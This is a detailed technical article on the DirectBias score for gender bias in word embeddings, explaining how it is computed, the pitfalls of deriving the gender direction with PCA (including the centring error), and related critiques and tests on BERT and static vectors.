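# The DirectBias measure of gender bias in word vectors and in generated text

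## What are word vectors, and when are they called gender-biased?

DirectBias is a score for gender bias in a word embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers called its vector. A program learns these numbers from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the score. It takes words that should be gender-neutral, such as most occupation names, and averages how strongly their vectors align with a "gender direction", which represents the difference between female and male words. The meaning of a given score depends on how the vectors were produced and on what counts as bias.

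### How text becomes vectors

A program sets the numbers in a word embedding by adjusting them repeatedly until they work well for a task about neighbouring words. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, the best-known family of these programs, which comes in two forms. The continuous bag-of-words form (CBOW) predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the words around it, four before and four after in the set-up that worked best. Skip-gram uses a single word to predict the words within a certain range on either side of it. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) proposed the method of the same name, which first counts how often each pair of words occurs together in the whole corpus. It then fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word,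 approximates the logarithm of that pair's count.

Under all these methods, a word's vector depends on the words that appear around it. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) gives the example of *school* and *university*, which appear in similar contexts, so training moves their vectors closer together, although the program has no information about what a school is. Likewise, if writers use *nurse* in the same kinds of sentences as *she* and *mother*, its vector ends up near theirs. The procedure does not distinguish patterns that come from a word's definition from those that come from the make-up of the workforce or from a stereotype.

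### Length, cosine and projection

One can picture a vector of 300 numbers as an arrow in a space of 300 dimensions. Its length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. To compare two arrows u and v, multiply them number by number and add up the results, which gives the dot product u · v. Dividing by both lengths leaves the cosine, which depends on the angle alone:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

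The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they point in opposite directions. The projection of a vector u onto a direction is the length of the shadow u casts along that direction, with a minus sign if the shadow points the opposite way. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and its projection onto the horizontal axis is 3, so its cosine with that axis is 3/5, or 0.6. Scaled to length 1, the vector becomes (0.6, 0.8), and its projection is also 0.6. Bolukbasi and colleagues scale every word vector to length 1, so in their work a word's projection onto a direction equals its cosine with that direction.

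### Static and contextual vectors

Word2vec and GloVe produce static vectors, so a word has the same vector wherever it occurs, whatever its sense. This is awkward for *man*, which can mean a male person or humanity at large, and can also be an exclamation (*oh man!*) or a verb (*man the station*). Language models instead compute contextual vectors, which depend on the sentence the word is in. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) illustrates the difference with *dog* in a sentence about a dog running on a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back. The word has the same static vector in both sentences but a different contextual vector in each.

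Ethayarajh measured how well a single fixed vector could stand in for a word's contextual vectors in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are long out of date. In every layer of all three, a fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation among a word's contextual vectors, on average. In the last layer of GPT-2, two words picked at random also had a cosine of almost 1, which would indicate near-synonyms in a static table, where unrelated words have cosines close to 0. A measure designed for a static table therefore needs further work before it can be used on contextual vectors.

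### Why a difference between two words came to be read as a meaning

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took the vector for *king*, subtracted *man*, added *woman*, and got a point very close to *queen*. Their vectors came from a recurrent neural network, a language model that reads text one word at a time, though people often credit the example to word2vec. They proposed that a relation between words shows up as a constant offset between their vectors. For example, *apple* minus *apples* is roughly *car* minus *cars*, so that difference can be treated as "singular as against plural". Likewise, if *woman* minus *man* is roughly *queen* minus *king*, the difference can be treated as gender, and one can then measure how far any other word lies in that direction.

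The regularity is real but approximate. On 8,000 grammatical puzzles such as "*good* is to *better* as *rough* is to what?", the offset method found the right word almost 40% of the time, compared with far less than 1% for guessing. Pennington and colleagues reached 75% with GloVe on a different set of 19,544 puzzles, some about grammar and some about people and places.

In the word2vec paper, Mikolov and colleagues discard the words of the question before they search for the nearest answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain in an appendix that such a rule is needed because, for many puzzles, the nearest word would otherwise be the one the puzzle started from. The rule does little harm with kings and queens, but it matters a good deal with occupations, because a search that has to complete "*man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to ..." cannot return *doctor*, which most people would call the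 unbiased answer.

### What the Google News vectors contained

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with a public word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles. It contains 300-dimensional vectors for 3 million words and phrases. They took the 50,000 most frequent entries and kept the short lower-case ones, which left 26,377. Professional journalists had written many of the articles, so one might have hoped for little stereotyping.

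They then projected the vectors for occupation names onto the difference between the vectors for *she* and *he*, leaving out words like *businesswoman* whose spelling shows the gender. They preferred this pair to *woman* and *man* because pronouns are frequent and have fewer other meanings. The occupations at the *she* end were *homemaker*, *nurse*, *receptionist*, *librarian*, *socialite* and *hairdresser*, and those at the *he* end were *maestro*, *skipper*, *protege*, *philosopher*, *captain* and *architect*.

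Such leanings partly match what people regard as stereotypes. Ten US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, marked each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rankings of occupations by projection and by crowd rating had a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The agreement is clear but loose, and many individual occupations must rank quite differently in the two lists. An average over many occupations is therefore more reliable than a verdict on any one of them.

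Embeddings agreed more closely with each other. When Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the projection with GloVe vectors trained on a crawl of the web, the two orderings of the occupations correlated at 0.81. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) compared Google News and web-crawl vectors with a different measure and found a correlation of 0.86. The leanings are therefore not specific to one news archive or one training program.

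In the experiment that gave the 2016 paper its title, a program searched for both missing words in the analogy "*she* is to x as *he* is to y." It scored each pair by the cosine between x minus y and *she* minus *he*, and discarded pairs whose vectors were more than 60 degrees apart, to keep the two words related. Ten workers judged whether each of the top 150 pairs made sense as an analogy and, separately, whether it reflected a gender stereotype.

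Twenty-nine of the 150 pairs (about 19%) got stereotype votes from at least five of the ten raters. *Sewing* and *carpentry* got nine such votes, as did *nurse* and *surgeon*, and *midwife* and *doctor* got all ten. Seventy-two pairs, such as *queen* and *king* or *waitress* and *waiter*, got at least five votes as appropriate analogies. Some pairs got at least five votes in both categories. *Hairdresser* and *barber*, for example, got six as appropriate and five as a stereotype. At least a third of the pairs didn't reach five votes in either category.

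The 19% covers only the pairs that line up best with *she* and *he*, so it doesn't estimate how much of the vocabulary is stereotyped. And because a pair needs two different words, the program could never propose that *she* is to *surgeon* as *he* is to *surgeon*. The occupation projections don't have this flaw, since a word's projection can be zero, so they are better evidence of bias in the vectors.

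### Why not simply count words?

Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that counting how often *nurse* occurs next to *female* and next to *male*, though simpler than using geometry, is systematically misleading. Writers mention gender when it is unexpected and leave it out when readers will assume it, so *male nurse* is several times more frequent in text than *female nurse*, and *female quarterback* is many times more frequent than *male quarterback*. Judged by these counts, nursing would appear to be a more male occupation than playing quarterback.

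In the embedding, *nurse* is still closer to *female* than to *male*. The vector draws on all the contexts in which the word appears, including the many sentences that don't state the nurse's gender but may have *she* or *her* nearby. Bolukbasi and colleagues say that embeddings may get around this reporting bias "in some cases". But *male* itself falls on the female side of their gender direction, and they speculate that phrases like *male nurse* could be the reason.

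### Which leanings count as bias

The vector for *brother* is closer to the vector for *man* than to the one for *woman*, but this isn't called bias because the word itself refers to a man. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore separate gender-specific words, which refer to one gender by definition (*brother*, *sister*, *businesswoman*), from all other words, which they call gender-neutral. To find the gender-specific words, they searched dictionary definitions for words like *female* and *husband*, then checked the results by hand. This left 218 of the 26,377 words in the vocabulary. When in doubt, they called a word neutral. *Vest* is neutral, even though the dictionary defines it as a men's undergarment, because people of any gender can wear one. But they classed *beard* and *estrogen* as gender-specific, although some women have beards and men's bodies contain small amounts of estrogen.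 They acknowledge that the choice is subjective and say it should ideally suit the application. The word vectors can't determine which words are neutral, and any score that averages over neutral words depends on this choice.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" defines direct bias as an association between a gender-neutral word and a clear gender pair, such as *woman* and *man*. If *nurse* is closer to one word in the pair than to the other, that difference suggests bias. Closeness to *woman* alone does not, because *nurse* is also fairly close to *man*, since all three words refer to people. DirectBias measures this kind of bias.

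Indirect bias lies between two neutral words. *Receptionist* is much closer to *softball* than to *football*, probably because both *receptionist* and *softball* have female associations. One could delete every gendered word from the table and the link would still be there. To estimate how much of a similarity is due to gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues remove from each of the two vectors w and v its component along the gender direction, call what remains w⊥ and v⊥, and work out what share of the similarity has gone:

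β(w, v) = (cos(w, v) - cos(w⊥, v⊥)) / cos(w, v)

The share is 67% for *receptionist* and *softball*. For *pitcher* and *softball* it is -1%, or practically zero, as it should be for two words related through the game. A shared gender leaning does not prove indirect bias. For example, *mathematician* and *geometry* both lean male, but they would be close anyway.

Another common measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues modelled on a psychological test of how quickly people pair concepts. WEAT uses two sets of target words and two sets of attribute words. For each target word, it subtracts the average cosine with one attribute set from the average cosine with the other. It then averages these differences within each target set and reports the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. With male and female names as targets and career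 and family words as attributes, the gap was 1.81, out of a maximum of 2. WEAT compares two groups of target words with each other, whereas DirectBias needs only one group and a direction.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also use the word "bias" differently, to mean any prior information, harmful or not, and they keep "prejudice" for the harmful kind. One reason to separate the two is that much of what the vectors encode about occupations accurately reflects who does the job. Across 50 occupations, the female association of the word's vector correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in that occupation who were women in 2015. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, defines gender bias as systematic negative treatment of individuals because of their gender, so a vector's association with one gender is not enough on its own to count as bias.

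Bolukbasi and colleagues concede that the leanings could be useful statistics in some applications, but they still recommend neutrality because of what software might do with them. They give the hypothetical example of a search engine that uses word vectors to rank the web pages of computer science students. If two pages differ only in the names John and Mary, and the embedding places *John* nearer to programming terms, the engine ranks John's page higher. They did not build or test such an engine, but the example shows how software could use a true statement about a workforce to treat one person in it unequally.

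## How is the DirectBias score calculated?

To calculate DirectBias, an evaluator needs a word embedding and two word lists. One contains defining pairs, such as *she* and *he*, whose two words should differ only in gender. The other contains the neutral words. The calculation has four steps:

1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. Use the defining pairs to find the gender direction, g, and scale it to length 1 as well.
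3. Take the cosine of each neutral word's vector with g.
4. Drop any minus signs, raise each result to a power c, and average over the neutral words.

Bolukbasi and colleagues write this as

DirectBias_c = (1 / |N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

where the sum runs over every word w in the set N of neutral words, |N| is the number of words in that set, and the bars around the cosine mean its absolute value. The evaluator chooses c.

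Suppose that N has only three words and that g points towards the female end. With invented cosines of 0.30, -0.10 and 0.02, the results are:

| Calculation | *nurse* | *captain* | *baker* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with g, sign kept | 0.30 | -0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| DirectBias, c = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DirectBias, c = 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| DirectBias, c = 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.033 |

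### What the exponent does

Bolukbasi and colleagues use c to set how strict the measurement is. At the strictest setting, c = 0, a word counts as 0 if its vector is exactly perpendicular to g and as 1 otherwise, so the score is the share of neutral words with any gender component. They suggest this setting for uses like college admissions, where even a slight preference for one gender would be unacceptable.

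In practice c = 0 is close to useless, because training almost never produces a vector exactly perpendicular to g. The documentation of Responsibly, a Python library that implements the score, includes a run that removes the gender component from the neutral words' vectors. The c = 1 score drops to about 0.000000002, which is just rounding error. But any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so the c = 0 score would still be 1. An exact zero would also give 1, because Python returns 1 for 0 to the power 0. An evaluator who wants to use c = 0 has to choose a cut-off below which a cosine counts as zero.

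At c = 1 the score is simply the average size of the cosines. This is the usual choice. Responsibly uses it by default, and Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, leave the exponent out of their formula altogether, which amounts to the same thing. (Responsibly's gender module also ignores the user's choice of c, and falls back to 1, if the user supplies a different list of neutral words.)

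With c = 2, DirectBias is the average share of each vector's squared length that lies along g. By Pythagoras's theorem, a vector's squared length is the sum of its squared projections onto perpendicular directions, so for a vector of length 1 the squared cosine is the share along g. Squaring also gives more weight to the strongest leanings. In the example, *nurse* supplies 71% of the total at c = 1 and 90% at c = 2. Three words with cosines of 0.14 each would match the example's score at c = 1 but would score only about 0.020 at c = 2.

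Since the absolute value of a cosine is at most 1, raising the exponent c can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so scores calculated with different values of c are not comparable. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that, for any fixed c of 0 or more, the score lies between 0 and 1 for every embedding. Even on this shared scale, equal scores don't necessarily mean equal bias.

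### Absolute and signed averages

Taking the absolute value of each cosine prevents biases in opposite directions from cancelling out. If the evaluator keeps the minus signs, the three cosines in the example average 0.07, about half the DirectBias score, because the male leaning of *captain* cancels part of the female leaning of *nurse*. If the cosines were 0.30, -0.30 and 0, the signed average would be zero despite one strongly female and one strongly male occupation, while DirectBias would be 0.20. Schröder and colleagues argue that a measure should never rate a set of words as unbiased if any word in it is biased, because individual biases can do harm even if they cancel out on average.

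DirectBias doesn't show which way the words lean. A score of 0.14 could come from occupations that all lean male, all lean female, or split evenly. Combining DirectBias with the signed average of the cosines shows how much each direction contributes. Half the sum of the two averages is the female-leaning part of the score, 0.107 in the example, and half their difference is the male-leaning part, 0.033. Both averages use the same cosines, so an evaluator can easily report both.

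### The ten defining pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues chose ten defining pairs and tested whether they matched people's idea of gender. They asked crowd workers for words that are female or male by definition, such as *waitress* and *menswear*, and for words with a stereotypical gender, such as *sewing* and *football*. From each list, they kept the 50 words suggested most often for each gender. They then used each pair to sort the words by gender, a task in which guessing would be right half the time. With the pair *she* and *he*, for example, they counted a word as female if its vector was closer to *she* than to *he*.

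| Defining pair | Definitional words sorted correctly | Stereotypical words sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| *she*, *he* | 92% | 89% |
| *her*, *his* | 84% | 87% |
| *woman*, *man* | 90% | 83% |
| *Mary*, *John* | 75% | 87% |
| *herself*, *himself* | 93% | 89% |
| *daughter*, *son* | 93% | 91% |
| *mother*, *father* | 91% | 85% |
| *gal*, *guy* | 85% | 85% |
| *girl*, *boy* | 90% | 86% |
| *female*, *male* | 84% | 75% |

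All ten pairs do far better than guessing. The pair *female* and *male* is the worst at sorting stereotypes, which fits with *male* unexpectedly falling on the female side of the gender direction. But the test uses words that people readily think of as gendered, so it gives less assurance about the small cosines that make up most of a DirectBias score.

### Three ways to get the gender direction

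The simplest gender direction is the difference between one pair of vectors, usually *she* minus *he*, scaled to length 1. It is easy to interpret, but it also includes every other difference between the two words. *Grandmother* minus *grandfather* also reflects the use of *grandfather* as a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues say the differences for separate pairs also point in different directions because each pair has its own stereotypes and because word counts in any finite body of text are partly random.

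Averaging the differences over several pairs partly cancels such quirks. How the female and male words are paired doesn't affect the average, because adding up the differences gives the same result as adding up the female vectors and subtracting the male ones. Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics* describes a close variant, which scales each group's sum to length 1 before subtracting. The result points in a slightly different direction unless the two sums were equally long before scaling.

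Bolukbasi and colleagues used a third method, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the evaluator handles the centring correctly, the first principal component of the pair differences is the direction with the largest sum of squared projections. Squaring gives long differences more weight than short ones and stops opposite projections from cancelling.

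PCA can pick the wrong direction, as Schröder and colleagues show with a two-dimensional example. Suppose two word pairs have the differences (1, 2) and (1, -2). Their average is (1, 0), which is horizontal. But the squared projections add up to 2 along the horizontal and 8 along the vertical, so PCA picks the vertical, where the two differences have opposite signs. In this example, a word whose vector lies along the vertical has a DirectBias of 1, even though it is equally close to the female and male words on average. A word along the horizontal, where the differences have the same sign, has a DirectBias of 0.

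Schröder and colleagues found something similar with real vectors. For 25 gender pairs from a version of BERT, the first component mostly reflected two pairs whose differences were unlike all the others. Without those two pairs, the first component represented the remaining 23 better. They advise checking how well the first component matches the individual pair differences before using it as g. If the differences are nearly parallel and similar in length, the choice of method matters little.

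### The centring trap

Another pitfall of PCA comes from how standard software implements it. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *PCA*, a widely used Python implementation, first centres the data by subtracting the average of all the input vectors from each one. This is usually what people want, but here it removes the average they are looking for.

Suppose an evaluator calculates the difference for each of n pairs, always as female minus male. Call the average difference m. Each pair's difference d_i is then m plus a deviation e_i, and the deviations add up to zero:

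d_i = m + e_i

Centring subtracts the mean m from every difference, and PCA then finds the direction along which the results vary most. For example, the differences (1, 0.1), (1, -0.1) and (1, 0) are almost identical, and the horizontal is the natural choice of gender direction. After centring they become (0, 0.1), (0, -0.1) and (0, 0), and the first principal component is vertical. If all the differences were equal, centring would reduce them to zero and leave the first component undefined, while their average would still give the shared direction exactly. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), which compares ways to change a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state, makes this point about differences between paired inputs.

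One remedy is to include each difference with both signs, as Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) do in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*. For every *she* minus *he* there is then a *he* minus *she*, so the average is zero and centring changes nothing. PCA looks for the direction u, of length 1, with the largest total of squared projections. Counting each pair once, that total is

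Σ (d_i · u)² = n(m · u)² + Σ (e_i · u)²

The first term on the right measures how well u matches the average difference. This term disappears when software centres one-sided differences. In the example with three pairs, including both signs of each difference makes the horizontal direction the first component, with 99% of the variance.

Another remedy is to centre each pair on its own midpoint. Subtracting the midpoint of *she* and *he* from *she* leaves half of *she* minus *he*, and subtracting it from *he* leaves the same vector with the opposite sign. These are the vectors from the both-signs method, halved, so PCA returns the same direction.

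Bolukbasi and colleagues describe the step in two ways. In their section on the gender direction, they say they "took the ten gender pair difference vectors" and computed the principal components, without mentioning centring. In their debiasing algorithm, they centre each defining set on its own mean, which also works for sets of more than two words, as one might need for race or religion. The first description is better described as incomplete than as mistaken, because PCA without centring gives the correct direction even from one-sided differences. A comment in Responsibly's code, however, calls it a mistake.

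The omission has misled at least one reader. In 2018 or earlier, the programmer user2969402 described in the Stack Overflow thread *pca on word2vec embeddings* an attempt to reproduce the result with the same Google News vectors and the same ten pairs. The programmer ran scikit-learn's PCA on one-sided differences. The first component explained 28% of the variance, compared with more than 60% in the published chart, and the second explained 25%. The pattern looked much like that of randomly chosen vectors, so one could easily have concluded that the embedding had no gender direction.

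A reply quotes the code that Bolukbasi and colleagues released, which centres each pair on its midpoint. The person replying recreated the published chart by running this code on the ten pairs, so the released code avoids the trap. It does differ from the paper in a smaller way. According to the chart's caption, each difference has length 1, but the quoted function does not rescale the differences, so pairs that lie further apart have more influence on g. Two toolkits, Responsibly and Fair Embedding Engine (*Source code for fee.visualize.pca_components*), use the same midpoint method, although Fair Embedding Engine describes its input simply as "differences".

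In the failed attempt, the tenth component explained essentially none of the variance, because subtracting the average from ten vectors leaves at most nine independent directions. An evaluator who sees a last component with almost no variance has probably centred one-sided differences. Responsibly uses a cruder check, stopping with an error if the first component explains less than half of the variance. Without some check, an evaluator could calculate DirectBias from the wrong g and still get a plausible number between 0 and 1.

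The problem persists in the work of Kresin and colleagues, who use one-sided differences (male minus female) and "assume" that they average to zero. The differences can't average to zero if the pairs share a gender direction, because their average would point along that direction. The formula is correct as written because it has no centring step, but anyone who passes the same differences to standard software, which centres them, will lose the average.

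Researchers who work with the internal vectors of language models face the same choice. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering such models, offers both midpoint-centred PCA and PCA on one-sided differences. *HeadEdit* (2026), a method for adjusting a model's behaviour, centres its paired differences by default. In a test of when models call external tools, the eight leading components kept only 43% of the squared length of the average difference for a Llama model, compared with 62% for Qwen and 80% for Gemma. This made steering the Llama model less effective. Centring does not completely remove the shared direction when the differences vary in size along it.

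PCA also leaves the sign of g undetermined, since a direction and its opposite explain the same variance. This doesn't affect DirectBias, which ignores signs, but it can reverse the signed average and make female leanings look male. If necessary, Responsibly flips g so that *she* minus *he* projects positively onto it.

### Who decides which words are neutral

The evaluator chooses the words in N. Bolukbasi and colleagues define N as the words that "should be gender-neutral for the application in question", so a developer of recruitment software and a historian of newspapers could reasonably use different lists. They themselves listed the 218 gender-specific words instead, because these are much rarer, and treated every other word as neutral.

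The score depends partly on which words the list exempts. The list includes *ballerina*, *handyman*, *housewife*, *obstetrics* and *feminism*, but a different evaluator might well count *handyman* or *obstetrics* as neutral words with a strong stereotype. Moving such words into N would probably raise the score, because the words most likely to look gender-specific are also likely to have large cosines with g.

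For the full vocabulary of 3 million entries, Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a classifier on the 218 words and used it to label the entries they hadn't checked, which brought the gender-specific list to 6,449. The classifier labelled well over 99% of test words correctly, but labelling every word neutral would have been correct 99.2% of the time. When they weighted the two classes equally, its accuracy was 95%. Its F-score, which combines the share of gender-specific words it finds with the share of its findings that are correct, was only 0.63 out of 1. The files released with their code contain a shorter list of 1,441 gender-specific words, probably because the example command there limits the program to 50,000 words. Two evaluators who follow the original method can therefore end up with different neutral words.

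Mirzaev and colleagues argue that no list of neutral words or defining pairs is canonical, even if a crowd has approved it. They recommend treating each list as a sample from the possible words, drawing many such samples, and reporting how much the score varies. This is more informative than a single score, but someone must still decide which words are eligible.

The standard formula gives every neutral word the same weight, so a rare occupation counts as much as a common one. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose this for simplicity and suggest weighting words by frequency as an alternative. If *nurse*, *captain* and *baker* made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the occurrences in the example, the c = 1 score would rise from 0.14 to about 0.21. Weighting better reflects the ordinary text that software processes, but a few frequent words can then dominate the score.

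### The original result

Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated their published score using 327 occupation names as N, rather than the whole neutral vocabulary. With c = 1, they got 0.08 on the Google News vectors. Responsibly gets 0.073 on the same vectors, possibly because it leaves out occupation names that it classes as gender-specific.

A vector with a cosine of 0.08 makes an angle of about 85 degrees with g, so it is nearly perpendicular. The square of 0.08 is 0.0064, so g accounts for about 0.6% of the vector's squared length. The average share across the 327 occupations must be at least this large, because the average of the squared cosines is never smaller than the square of the average cosine.

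Bolukbasi and colleagues write that the score "confirms that many occupation words have substantial component along the gender direction". The average alone can't confirm that, because it would be about 0.08 both if every occupation had a cosine near 0.08 and if 33 of them had cosines of 0.8 and the other 294 had cosines of 0. Distinguishing these cases requires the individual projections. Judging whether 0.08 is substantial also requires knowing what vectors unrelated to gender would score.

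## Can gender be captured by a single direction?

DirectBias treats g as a stand-in for gender, so a score is only as good as that direction. It relies on four assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold:

- The differences within the defining pairs are roughly parallel, so there is one shared direction to find.
- The direction along which those differences vary most is the shared one.
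- Gender has two values and the embedding encodes it linearly, so that a vector moving in a straight line along g becomes steadily more female or more male.
- The two words in a pair differ in gender and in nothing else.

### How parallel are the pairs?

Bolukbasi and colleagues start with what they call a caricature, in which the vector for *grandmother* is *wise* plus *gal* and the vector for *grandfather* is *wise* plus *guy*. Subtracting the second from the first cancels *wise* and leaves *gal* minus *guy*. If every pair worked this way, all the differences would be identical and any of them could serve as g. They note that the differences vary between real pairs because of second meanings, stereotypes specific to one pair, and chance in the word counts.

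The evidence from Bolukbasi and colleagues supports a looser claim, that the ten gender pairs have something in common that chance would not produce. When they ran PCA on the ten differences, the first component held most of the variance, far more than any other. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on ten random vectors of length 1 in 300 dimensions and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. Random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each component holds roughly a tenth of the variance and the shares decline gradually. Bolukbasi and colleagues only "hypothesize" that the first component captures gender, and they allow that gender might need more than one dimension.

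Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured how closely the same ten differences align in the same Google News vectors. The average cosine between them was 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. For differences between randomly chosen words, the average was 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.09. An average of 0.5 is therefore very high for this embedding, though the ten differences are still far from parallel.

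The two results are consistent because one component can dominate even when nearly half the variation is specific to individual pairs. If all the cosines between the ten differences were 0.5, the first component would account for 55% of the variance, yet each difference would still be 42 degrees away from it. In the 2026 study by Kresin and colleagues, the first component accounted for about 48%.

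A dominant component also doesn't prove that the shared part is gender, since ten pairs of singular and plural nouns would probably produce one too. The better evidence is that the ten gender pairs sort words that people consider gendered far more accurately than guessing.

### When PCA picks the wrong direction

Schröder and colleagues tested the second assumption mathematically. They call a neutral word unbiased if its average cosine with the female words equals its average cosine with the male words. They then set two requirements for a bias score:

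- **Comparability:** the score's lowest and highest possible values must not depend on which words represent the two groups.
- **Trustworthiness:** the score must equal its "no bias" value if every neutral word is unbiased, and only then.

DirectBias meets the first requirement, comparability, because its range is always 0 to 1. WEAT's score for a single word doesn't, because its maximum is the distance between the average female vector and the average male vector, which ranged from 0.198 (DistilRoBERTa) to 5.206 (XLNet) across ten language models. The averages of vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so the XLNet figure evidently comes from vectors that weren't scaled to length 1. But comparability doesn't ensure that the direction measured in each embedding is gender.

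Schröder and colleagues use a two-dimensional counterexample to prove that DirectBias fails the second requirement. In it, PCA picks the vertical axis although the average difference is horizontal. A version with simple numbers, with the female word first in each pair, is (-1, 2) with (1, -2), and (-1, -2) with (1, 2). Both female words are on the left and both male words are on the right. The midpoint of each pair is already zero, so centring errors do not cause the mismatch.

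| Neutral word | Cosines with the female words | Cosines with the male words | Gap between the averages | DirectBias, g from PCA | DirectBias, g from the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.89, -0.89 | -0.89, 0.89 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | -0.45, -0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.89 | 0 | 1 |

The word at (0, 1) is about 1.4 away from the female word of the first pair and about 3.2 away from the male word. In the second pair these distances are reversed. Schröder and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the word as equidistant from the two words in each pair, since its distances to the female and male words are equal only on average. Their proof still holds because their definition of bias uses averages. But someone who defines bias pair by pair could reasonably call the word biased with respect to both pairs, in opposite directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues come close to that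 view, since their debiasing method aims to make each neutral word equidistant from both words in every pair.

If one accepts the definition based on averages, the mean difference solves the problem. Let f be the average of the female vectors and m the average of the male vectors, after scaling each word's vector to length 1. For a neutral word w, also of length 1, the gap between its average cosines is

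w · f - w · m = w · (f - m) = ‖f - m‖ cos(w, f - m)

The gap is therefore zero exactly when w is perpendicular to f - m. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) proposed a score called SAME, built on this direction. With two groups, SAME is DirectBias with c = 1 and the mean difference as g. It requires f and m to be clearly different, because otherwise f - m is mostly noise.

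The counterexample requires pairs whose differences point in partly opposite directions. Its two differences have a cosine of -0.6, an angle of about 127 degrees, and the 2021 paper calls the case extreme. With two differences of equal length, PCA gives the same direction as the mean whenever the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. With more pairs, if every two differences have a positive cosine, the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices of positive numbers, implies that the first component has a cosine of the same sign with all of them. This assumes PCA without the centring error. A few long or tightly clustered differences can still pull the component towards themselves, but they can't make it place the female and male words of any pair in the wrong order.

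### Tests on BERT

Contradictory or unrelated pairs are a more realistic concern in language models. In the BERT experiment where two outlying pairs out of 25 determined the first component, Schröder and colleagues found very low correlations between the pairs' directions, even among the other 23. Taking the mean would not have justified assuming a single direction. If 25 differences of equal length were all perpendicular to each other, their mean would be 78 degrees from each of them.

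In the 2021 paper, Schröder and colleagues tested whether the choice between PCA and the mean matters when the right answer is known. They gave each of 258 occupations a probability of appearing with male pronouns, such as 60% for *nurse*, and inserted the occupations into 30 template sentences. They then trained BERT further on these sentences with the pronouns hidden, so it had to learn the probabilities. They made 330 such models with different sets of probabilities and kept only those whose pronoun predictions on new sentences matched the training data well enough.

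They then checked how well each word's score reflected its planted bias. On average, the scores based on the mean difference accounted for about 40% of the variation between occupations, compared with about 10% for DirectBias with PCA. DirectBias was also less stable. Across five models they trained with the same planted probabilities, the spread of its word scores varied about two and a half times as much as with SAME.

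Part of the gap may arise because the mean-difference scores kept their signs in this test while DirectBias ignored them, so the two methods differed in more than the choice of g. A fairer test would have kept the sign for both. The angles between the two directions still give some support to the paper's explanation. They averaged 11 degrees in models where DirectBias did about as well as SAME and 18 degrees in models where it did much worse. An 18-degree tilt can change a word's cosine from 0 to as much as about 0.3, which is large when the average absolute cosine in a real embedding may be only 0.08.

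Even the better direction captured less than half of the variation in a typical model, and results differed widely between models. Schröder and colleagues suggest that some of the models may encode the biases non-linearly.

### Is gender linear?

Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested whether gender bias in static word vectors lies in a linear subspace. They note that a complex social phenomenon need not follow a straight line or lie in a flat subspace. They used kernel PCA, which in effect maps the vectors non-linearly into a higher-dimensional space and finds principal components there. A flat subspace in that space can correspond to a curved surface in the original embedding. They removed the gender component in the higher-dimensional space and measured how much bias was left. If gender were curved, this should leave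 less bias than removing a flat subspace from the original embedding.

It mostly didn't. These are their results for the Google News vectors, where lower numbers mean less remaining bias. RBF, sigmoid and Laplace are three of the non-linear functions they tried.

| Test | Before removal | Linear | RBF | Sigmoid | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, career and family | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
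| WEAT, science and arts | 1.16 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.11 |
| Correlation of an occupation's original leaning with its number of male-leaning neighbours | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of a program guessing whether a word originally leaned female or male | 97.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 72.0% |

Polynomial functions up to the fourth degree gave similar results on WEAT. Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption, but they stress that the finding covers only their own non-linear methods and that a better non-linear method may exist. The RBF and sigmoid results are so close to the linear ones that these functions may have behaved almost linearly on these vectors, which would make the test less demanding than it looks. Changing the functions' settings made little difference.

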